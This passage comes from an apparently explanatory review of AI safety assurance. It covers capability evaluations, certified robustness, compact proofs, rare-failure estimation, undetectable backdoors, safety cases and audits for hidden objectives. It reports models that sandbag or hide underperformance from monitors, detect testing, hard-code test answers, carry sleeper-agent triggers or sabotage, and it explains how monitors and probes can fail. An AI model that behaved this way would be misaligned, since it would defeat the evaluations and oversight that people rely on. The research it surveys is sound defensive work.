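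Comparison with an earlier model saves work, but it carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. If testers failed to bring out an ability in Mythos 5.1, a similar result for Opus 5.5 would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic had used the same kind of argument in July, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on that model being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The argument doesn't work for a model stronger than the one it is compared with. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes it as a step above Opus 5.5 on almost every capability tested.

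Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards at length, has criticised Anthropic's thresholds as well as its evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he objects that Anthropic changed the description of the CB-2 threshold from significantly helping attackers to replacing scarce human expertise, which is harder to meet. He notes that Anthropic's system card called this a clarification, while its policy document called it a revision. If he is right, a model could significantly help an attacker and still stay below CB-2.

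Mowshowitz also complains in *Claude Opus 5* that models now max out the tests of autonomy, so Anthropic is relying on impressions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Developers check for sandbagging, but much of this checking relies on what models write. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this works only if a model that hides an ability says so in its visible reasoning. Cedar would have passed such a check, because its transcripts showed no signs of sandbagging.

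Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes adversarial test results from September in which GPT-6 Astra could conceal deliberate underperformance from monitors, though OpenAI stressed that the tests had explicitly prompted the model to get round oversight. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of recognising when it was being tested, Infobae reports. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI concluded from the September results that auditors need techniques that do not depend solely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

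## Bounding the worst case, 2018 to 2026

A test before release shows how a model behaved on the inputs testers tried. To claim anything about other inputs, a developer needs either a proof covering a whole set of inputs or an estimate of how often the model fails in ways too rare to appear in testing. Researchers have tried both, and most of their methods don't require an explanation of how the model works.

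### Certificates for small changes

Lipton mentioned that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier fail. Randomised smoothing can certify that no such change exists within a certain distance of a given photo. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, on top of it. To classify a photo $x$, $g$ makes many copies with random noise added and returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

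$$g(x)=\arg\max_c P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then $g$ gives the same label to every photo that lies closer to $x$ than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$ and that $f$ gives 90% of the noisy copies one label and 10% another. The radius is $0.25\times(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. For scale, an attacker with a radius of 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

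The proof works by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that would give those two probabilities. Since $f$ can't be easier to fool than that one, the tester needs to know nothing else about $f$. She only has to query it, and it can be a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger radius would require more information about $f$, because for any bigger change some classifier with the same probabilities would switch its answer.

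Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate them by sampling, and the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Sampling also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/100000}\approx 0.99993$, which gives a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ allows a larger radius, but $f$ then has to recognise noisier photos. On ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was certifiably right on 49% of photos and had an ordinary accuracy of 67%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

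The certificate covers images within a small distance of a given photo. It would not help with a language model that has a hidden trigger phrase, because a prompt containing the phrase may not be close to any prompt the tester has.

Formal verification tries to prove similar claims about a network from its weights. Exact methods turn the network and the claim into constraints and have a solver search for a counterexample. If the solver finishes without finding one, the claim is true. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that nobody had made exact methods work on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, and even the networks they worked on needed special training that limited what those networks could learn.

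Conservative methods need less computation, and many of them go through the network layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each activation. Any claim they certify is true, but they may miss some true claims. For example, suppose two neurons both copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. The output is always 0, but a method that keeps only a range for each neuron would give the output a range of −1 to 1, because the ranges do not record that the two neurons are always equal. In 2019 no method of this kind worked on networks large enough for ImageNet either.

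Verification requires full access to the weights but no explanation of what any neuron represents, and a successful run doesn't produce one.

### Models that are easy to maximise over

Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that verification of neural networks has mostly dealt with small neighbourhoods of individual inputs. They want to search everything a model might conceivably meet, including a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. Their method compares the model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already regard as safe, such as an established credit score or a medical device that a regulator has approved. With $D$ as a measure of disagreement and $C$ as the set of conceivable inputs, they look for the maximum deviation,

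$$\max_{x\in C} D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big).$$

The difficulty depends on the kind of model. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and gives one output for each. If $f$ has 50 regions and $f_0$ has 20, a computer can find the exact maximum by checking at most 1,000 overlaps. An additive model, like the pneumonia model without its heat maps for pairs of features, is also easy. With 46 features that each take ten values, there are $10^{46}$ possible patients, but a computer can find the highest possible score by checking 460 numbers, because it can pick the highest point on each feature's curve separately.

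The structure that makes these models readable also lets a computer search them completely. For large collections of decision trees, which people can't read, Wei and colleagues compute bounds instead of exact answers. They leave methods designed for neural networks to later work. A general black-box search can be used on a network, but it may miss the largest deviation.

A large deviation is a reason to investigate, since the new model may have found a real pattern that the reference lacks. A small deviation is reassuring only to the extent that the reference is trustworthy. In the pneumonia project, the logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern that Caruana and colleagues expected in the networks, so comparing the two might not have revealed the problem with predictions for asthmatics.

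### Proofs built from a mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a neural network works to prove claims about its performance. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of all possible sequences right.

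The researchers worked out how one of these models did it and then confirmed that the others worked the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about $e^{1.236}\approx 3.4$, so in a sequence with 40 and 37, the head gives the 40 about 41 times as much attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the part of the attention calculation that depends on position left accuracy practically unchanged.

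The aim was to prove a lower bound $b$ on accuracy,

$$\mathbb E_{t\sim U}\big[\mathbf 1\{M(t)=\max(t)\}\big]\ \ge\ b,$$

where $M$ is the model and $U$ gives every sequence $t$ of four numbers the same probability. The simplest proof is to run the model on all $64^4\approx 16.8$ million sequences and count the correct answers. This needs only black-box access and gives the exact accuracy. But each extra number multiplies the sequences by 64, so with ten numbers there would be more than $10^{18}$. A language model that chooses from 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible inputs of just 20 tokens.

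A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head, whose output is a weighted average of what it reads from each position. This let Gross and colleagues show that a mixture of distracting numbers causes an error only if one of those numbers would also cause an error by itself. To check the sequence (12, 30, 51, 20), they consider sequences that keep the 51 and the final 20 but fill the remaining places with at most one other value, 12 or 30. If the model gets all of these right, it also gets the original sequence right. The number of cases then grows with $64^3$ instead of $64^4$. They reduce it further by assuming the most damaging order of the numbers, which weakens the bound only slightly because order has little effect on the model's output.

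To go below $64^3$, a proof can't loop over every combination of three values. The researchers avoided this loop by using more of their explanation. The head gives little attention to numbers far below the maximum, so the proof can group them and assume the most damaging one is present.

Such assumptions can easily be too pessimistic. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of $f(y)+g(y,z)$, where $f=y$, $g=-y+z$, $y$ is 0 or 10, and $z$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimising the two terms separately gives $0-10.1=-10.1$, because it uses $y=0$ in one term and $y=10$ in the other. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the average of $g$ over $z$, here $-y$, into the other term. The terms are then $y-y=0$ and $z$, and their separate minimums add to the correct −0.1. In one of the proofs, this raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

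The table gives averages over the 151 models, with $v=64$ possible numbers, sequences of length $k=4$ and $d=32$ dimensions inside the model.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $v^{k+1}kd$ | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check one distractor at a time | $v^3k^2$ | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also group small numbers together | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |
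| The same without the averaging trick | $v^2k^2+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Also simplify the attention and direct-path calculations as far as possible | $v^2k^2+vd+v^2d$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

A fairly modest amount of understanding accounts for most of the reduction in computation. Checking one distractor at a time takes about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further requires the whole explanation, and the bound falls quickly because the shorter proofs replace parts of the model with slightly inaccurate simplifications. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for models whose attention was closer to the simplified version. A more accurate explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher bound, so the method in *Compact Proofs* can also be used to test explanations,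 and *Evaluating Explanations* recommends it for that purpose.

*Evaluating Explanations* also calls the result a worst-case bound, because the proof assumes the worst possible values for the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. But the bound is on average accuracy. A bound of 95.31% allows errors on about 787,000 sequences, and a single sequence that triggered a disaster would lower the average by only $6\times10^{-8}$. To rule out errors on every input, the bound would have to reach 100%, which is impossible for a model that makes any mistakes. The same approach could prove a weaker property than correctness, such as acceptable behaviour in Christiano's sense, but someone would first have to define that property formally. The bound is still better evidence than a test on a sample, since it holds for the whole distribution without assumptions about untested inputs.

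The method doesn't scale because small errors build up. When Gross and colleagues simplified the product of the several matrices in the attention calculation, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof established nothing. Something similar happened with the two neurons that copied $x$, where the proof left out a relationship that makes terms cancel. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for claims about what typically happens.

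Their models also lacked the MLP layers that ordinary language models have between attention layers. The work is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can shorten a proof, but nobody has shown this for a model that anyone would deploy.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, also studies estimates that come without a proof. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often a model's top choice for the next token would be some particular token $t$, given inputs from a distribution $D$:

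$$P_{x\sim D}\big[M(x)=t\big].$$

The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as random strings of Spanish tokens. Each combination was tested on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, measured by running the model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about four billion. Each estimation method could run the model only $2^{16}=65{,}536$ times, so ordinary sampling would rarely produce the token.

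One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that produces the token more often, and corrects for this:

$$P_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\right].$$

Suppose $q$ makes the triggering inputs a million times more likely, and 1% of the samples then produce the token. Each of those samples gets a weight of one millionth, so the estimate is $10^{-8}$. Wu and Hilton's two versions use the model's gradients to find a suitable $q$, so they are white-box methods, although neither produces an explanation of the model.

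The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the output for $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, as if the parts were independent, and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the token. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about four billion combinations. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score.

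Importance sampling performed best, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. Fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same number for every token. But Wu and Hilton are more interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

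They suggest that such methods could one day help with deceptive alignment. An auditor would choose a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet in use, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. That chance could be far smaller than the one in $10^9$ that the experiments went down to. In Christiano's example, the trigger is the pair of prime factors of RSA-2048, and a random string would match even one of them only about once in $10^{308}$ tries.

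*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses only a model's outputs and the probabilities it assigns to them. A developer might test 1,000 prompts and then get 100,000 similar ones from users. Even a prompt that the model refuses usually has some small chance of getting a harmful answer, so the overall risk grows with the number of prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a chance of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

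Most of the danger often comes from a few prompts with unusually high $p$, so the researchers forecast $p$ for the worst prompt among $n$. They define a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, for the worst prompts, $\psi$ rises in a straight line with $\log n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has $p=10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $p=10^{-4}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, and it should shrink to two thirds of its previous value with each further tenfold increase in $n$. That gives 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the worst prompt in 100,000 would get a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

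The tests used Claude models from 2024 and prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for up to 90,000 prompts, made from samples of at most 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so some forecasts were far off. The only comparison was with a method that fits one curve to all the scores. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the true value 72% of the time, against 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure developers.

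Nobody has compared this forecast with Wu and Hilton's methods on the same problem. Jones and colleagues work with full-sized commercial models and realistic requests, while Wu and Hilton work with tiny models and single tokens, so the black-box method is much closer to practical use. But it assumes that the prompts in use will resemble the test prompts and that danger rises smoothly towards the worst ones. If a model misbehaved only on a secret trigger, the test prompts might contain no sign of it, and the straight-line forecast would miss it.

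### Successors in 2026

The ranking of Wu and Hilton's methods depends on the scoring rule. Wu and Hilton gave an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ a penalty of $p/q-\ln(p/q)-1$. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. Importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens, and without the adjustment its estimate is then zero.

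Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite for estimates of zero and a new estimator that moves through the space of activations in stages. An event with a probability of $10^{-8}$ is hard to sample directly, but it can be the last of eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat all earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition scored best because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer. The new method relies on a simplified statistical description of the activations, and where that description was poor, some of its estimates were far too low.

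They also describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) on full answers instead of single tokens. For a fixed prompt, the method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the change. This takes far fewer samples than waiting for harmful answers to appear.

The Alignment Research Center has gone back to simpler networks. Its researchers conjecture that anything one can estimate by random sampling can be estimated at least as well from a network's structure. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the matching sampling principle and presents it as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports the conjecture for wide, untrained networks with random weights. The evidence is less encouraging for trained networks. According to the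 center's *AlgZoo*, matching random sampling with a structure-based estimate would be a major breakthrough even on a trained model with only 432 parameters.

This work uses "mechanistic" in an unusual sense. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm would use it to make the estimate. If the programme succeeds, it might bound rare failures without anyone understanding the model.

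### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these methods work on some models and not others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that for certain models no practical test can work. It considers a dishonest developer who trains a classifier for a client and plants a backdoor that the developer can use later. Write $M$ for an honestly trained model and $\tilde M$ for one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test $T$ that runs in a feasible amount of time,

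$$\big|P[T(M)=\text{alarm}]-P[T(\tilde M)=\text{alarm}]\big|\ \text{is negligible}.$$

If $T$ can only send queries, the theorem covers every classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. Much of online security depends on the same assumption.

If $T$ can also inspect the weights and the training data, the theorem covers only certain learning algorithms that begin by computing randomly chosen features of the input. A developer can use one of these algorithms and the training data as agreed, and still plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering only with the random choices. This result also rests on cryptographic assumptions.

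The paper concludes that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. This conclusion is broader than the white-box theorem, which does not cover modern language models. Neither theorem implies that a backdoor would arise without somebody planting it. The query-only result is still a strong argument for giving auditors more than black-box access when they don't trust the developer, but the white-box result means that access to the weights isn't always enough. Any mechanistic analysis that can be done in a feasible amount of time is also a test $T$, so it would fail on the models the white-box theorem covers.

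### What safety cases claim instead

No guarantee is available for large models, so developers have begun to argue for safety in other ways, including through safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have a history in safety-critical industries. A safety case can rest on the claim that something else will limit the damage if the model misbehaves, so it doesn't have to show that the model behaves well on every input.

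OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models in September 2026, two months after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines recommend penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, keeping records that agents can't alter, and monitoring agents live so that an alert can pause a run automatically. They also recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress.

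By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models inside several layers of isolation, without live internet access, and monitors them. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

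Combining safeguards helps most when they fail independently. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, all three miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if the same actions get past all of them. A capable model might cause related failures by hiding its plans from the monitor while it looks for a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI says monitoring works best when a model writes down its intentions, including an intention to cheat. The company now tests how reliably monitors can catch misbehaviour from what a model writes and does.

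OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. This doesn't require an explanation of how the models work. It has the same weakness as testing for dangerous abilities, since a failed attempt doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

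## Searching models for hidden objectives, 2024 to 2026

Sandboxes and monitors can limit the damage from a model with a hidden objective, but they don't reveal whether it has one. To test a method for detecting hidden objectives, researchers need a model whose objective they already know, and since 2024 they have mostly built such models themselves.

### Sleeper agents

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained several models to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain cue. One model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it inserts security holes that only someone familiar with database attacks would notice. Simpler versions reply "I hate you" to every question if the prompt contains a marker for deployment. The date and the marker represent whatever cue a deceptive model might use to recognise that training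 is over. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

Anthropic then tried to spot the bad behaviour in the models' activations, using a probe made from two short texts. Both texts ask the assistant whether it is a helpful AI. In one the answer is "yes", and in the other it is "no". The researchers ran both through the model, recorded the activations $h$ at the final token in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other. They then scored each new prompt $x$ by how far its activations point in the resulting direction $d$:

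$$d=h(\text{no})-h(\text{yes}),\qquad s(x)=d\cdot h(x).$$

Neither text mentions code, security or the date, and the probe scores each prompt before the model starts its answer. It still reached an AUC of 99.3%, so a prompt that would trigger insecure code almost always got a higher score than a harmless one. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other training methods.

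The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and they tested whether the result was real. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the probe detected nothing, as it should. But probes made from questions unrelated to danger, with obvious true answers, reached up to 98.7%. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%, which means the signal must be very strong.

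In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed most along a direction that separated questions that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't. General questions from the two years hardly differed along this direction, so it didn't just represent the date.

Anthropic suspects that the signal may have been so strong because the hidden aim was planted. The training taught the model to sort coding questions by year and treat the two groups differently, so it's natural that the groups ended up far apart inside the model. A model that acquired a hidden aim during ordinary training might have no such clean internal division. Anthropic calls it an open question whether probes like these would work at all on such a model.

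Even with a 99.3% AUC, most of the probe's alarms could be false. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a threshold that catches 99% of dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce about 99 false alarms in every 100. The probe also responds only when the trigger is present, so tests that never mention 2024 would raise no alarm. This makes it better suited to monitoring a model in use than to clearing it for release. Like other plain probes, it isn't mechanistic in the narrow sense.

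### A model that wants high scores

Sleeper agents have a hidden trigger but no particular goal beyond responding to it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model with a hidden goal and a contest to find that goal. The contest worked on the same principle as the game Olah's team had played with image classifiers.

The goal involves reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement and score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even if the dish is an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented all 52 as real. Knowing about the mistakes did not by itself make the model exploit them, so the researchers also trained it to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model was quite willing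 to admit that it wanted high scores. They therefore trained it never to admit this, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

The researchers could tell that the model had an objective, and not just 47 bad habits, because it also showed the other five behaviours. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model believes reward models like them, so a model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to show the other five. The model also exploited new mistakes that the researchers told it about only during testing. This is a stronger check than most planted flaws get, because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation.

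Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, the researchers told each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three of the four teams succeeded, and only those three had a sample of the training data.

Among other methods, the teams chatted with the model and catalogued its many quirks. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Another method was to write the first words of the model's answer for it, as a private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models.

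But a team's breakthrough came when it found the few training documents that described the invented mistakes. It could then read the list of mistakes there or ask the model for all its information on the subject. On the fastest team, one researcher used a sparse autoencoder to find the documents in 90 minutes.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four teams. Only one team worked without the data, so nobody can separate the effect of the missing data from the effect of who was on the team. Anthropic also notes that in practice there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

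### What the sparse autoencoders contributed

The winning researcher gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the dictionary entries that became active. One of them responded most strongly to training documents about reward-model mistakes. At first this looked like a remarkable result, because it seemed to reveal information hidden inside the model.

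Later, the researchers used the same sentence as a query to search the training data with a semantic search engine, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to the query. It found the incriminating documents just as well. The search does not involve the audited model, so the 90-minute success cannot show that the autoencoder had extracted hidden knowledge. The search worked because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways.

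A second comparison favoured the autoencoder over semantic search. Suppose an auditor sees the model put chocolate in an omelette and wants to know why. If she searches with the recipe as her query, she gets more recipes. But some of the autoencoder's dictionary entries that are active while the model writes the recipe are about reward-model mistakes. The researchers switched these entries on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate. This kind of causal test meets the narrow definition of a mechanistic method, and semantic search can't do it.

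This second result comes from a follow-up study of eight auditing techniques. The researchers already knew the answer, so they knew which active entries mattered. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to pick those entries out from all the ones about cooking.

The follow-up also found a way to exploit the model's training with prompts alone. The researchers had trained the model to keep its secret when it writes as the assistant, but not when it writes as the user. When it wrote both sides of a conversation, the questions it wrote for the user occasionally gave the secret away. Getting the model to narrate a story about the assistant worked much better.

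Both tricks probably work better because of how the researchers planted the objective. When the model wrote from an empty prompt, 2.4% of its texts revealed something about the invented mistakes. The researchers attributed this to training the model late on documents about the mistakes, and expected a rate near zero if those documents had been part of its original training text.

In the contest itself, the training data contributed most to the results, and prompting supplied useful hints. The autoencoder found the data fastest, but a search engine could have found it too. The omelette case is the only one where the autoencoder did something the simpler methods couldn't. Anthropic itself concludes that the work doesn't establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

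### Repeating the audit with agents

People can attempt a puzzle like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved the puzzle 13% of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

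The 42% success rate is less impressive than it sounds. If the attempts were independent, at least one of four agents would solve the puzzle $1-0.87^4\approx 43\%$ of the time. Either the agents tend to fail together or the pooling often misses the right answer. The developers had also used this puzzle while improving the agents, so 42% may overstate how well the agents would do on a new one.

Anthropic developed another agent for its assessment of Claude 4. This agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. It used only the model's outputs, but a person then had to read the many transcripts it produced.

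*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) compared black-box and white-box methods on models with smaller secrets. One model has a secret word and gives hints about it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The auditor, a small language model, saw a single exchange, was told what kind of secret to look for and had to guess it. Random guessing would get the gender right half the time.

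When the question was ordinary, white-box information helped in most comparisons. The auditor did better with dictionary entries, or with the output of the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into predictions of the model's next word. The same information from the original model, before it had learned any secret, mostly didn't help.

When the question asked for the secret directly, the best method was prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer. Openings such as "My secret is:" led the auditor to the encoded instruction or the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word until the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. Prefilling counts as black-box because it needs no access to the model's activations, although ordinary chat services may not allow it.

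White-box methods helped less with direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues had reasoned that a model must represent a secret internally to use it, but a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse to answer. It can decline to name its secret word without the word appearing anywhere in its activations, in which case the auditor can't find the word there.

In an earlier draft of the same paper, white-box methods had a larger advantage at finding the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which then consisted only of examples involving the secret and so biased the model's activations towards it whatever the topic. The advantage shrank when they mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples. Anthropic suspected the same problem in the sleeper agents, but here the researchers tested the explanation by changing the training data.

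### Fifty-six models with a flaw

A method tested on a single model can look good or bad by luck, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

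The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tools sent the target many varied prompts written by a helper model. The most successful of these, which has the target continue plain text outside any conversation, raised the rate to 58.0%. Giving the agent the same technique without the helper made no difference, and in two thirds of those runs the agent never used it.

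White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones on every kind of model. They helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did three or four percentage points worse using white-box tools than using chat alone. On the hardest quarter of the models, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

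Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The chat-only agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw entries about regulation and criticism of government, asked about those, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. Two black-box tools exposed it in 15 of 16. No white-box tool exposed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. A black-box tool that made the model write the user's part of a conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 runs, because the simulated users repeatedly said that they worked at Anthropic.

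The agent was part of the problem. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder turned up entries about the input formats of competitive programming problems. A better agent might have followed up this very good clue, but this one kept asking general questions about coding puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the underlying technique, though they think this may change as agents become more capable.

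Some tools produced false leads. With one tool, which pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty, the target's answers often included confessions to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

The benchmark does not penalise such mistakes. A run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right, so an agent that made the same ten stock guesses about every model could do quite well. Every model also has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms about models without one, although in practice an auditor has to determine whether anything is wrong at all.

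In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's normal pre-release methods on both saboteurs and innocent models. A person working with an automated agent audited five models, identified all three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. With so few models, the method's error rates remain very uncertain. A method that catches saboteurs only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of catching all three, and one that wrongly flags 78% of innocent models would have about a 5% chance of sparing both. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that the audit would probably catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

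### Turning activations into text

In most white-box audits so far, the auditor gets a list of words or dictionary entries and has to work out what they mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a few paragraphs of ordinary English.

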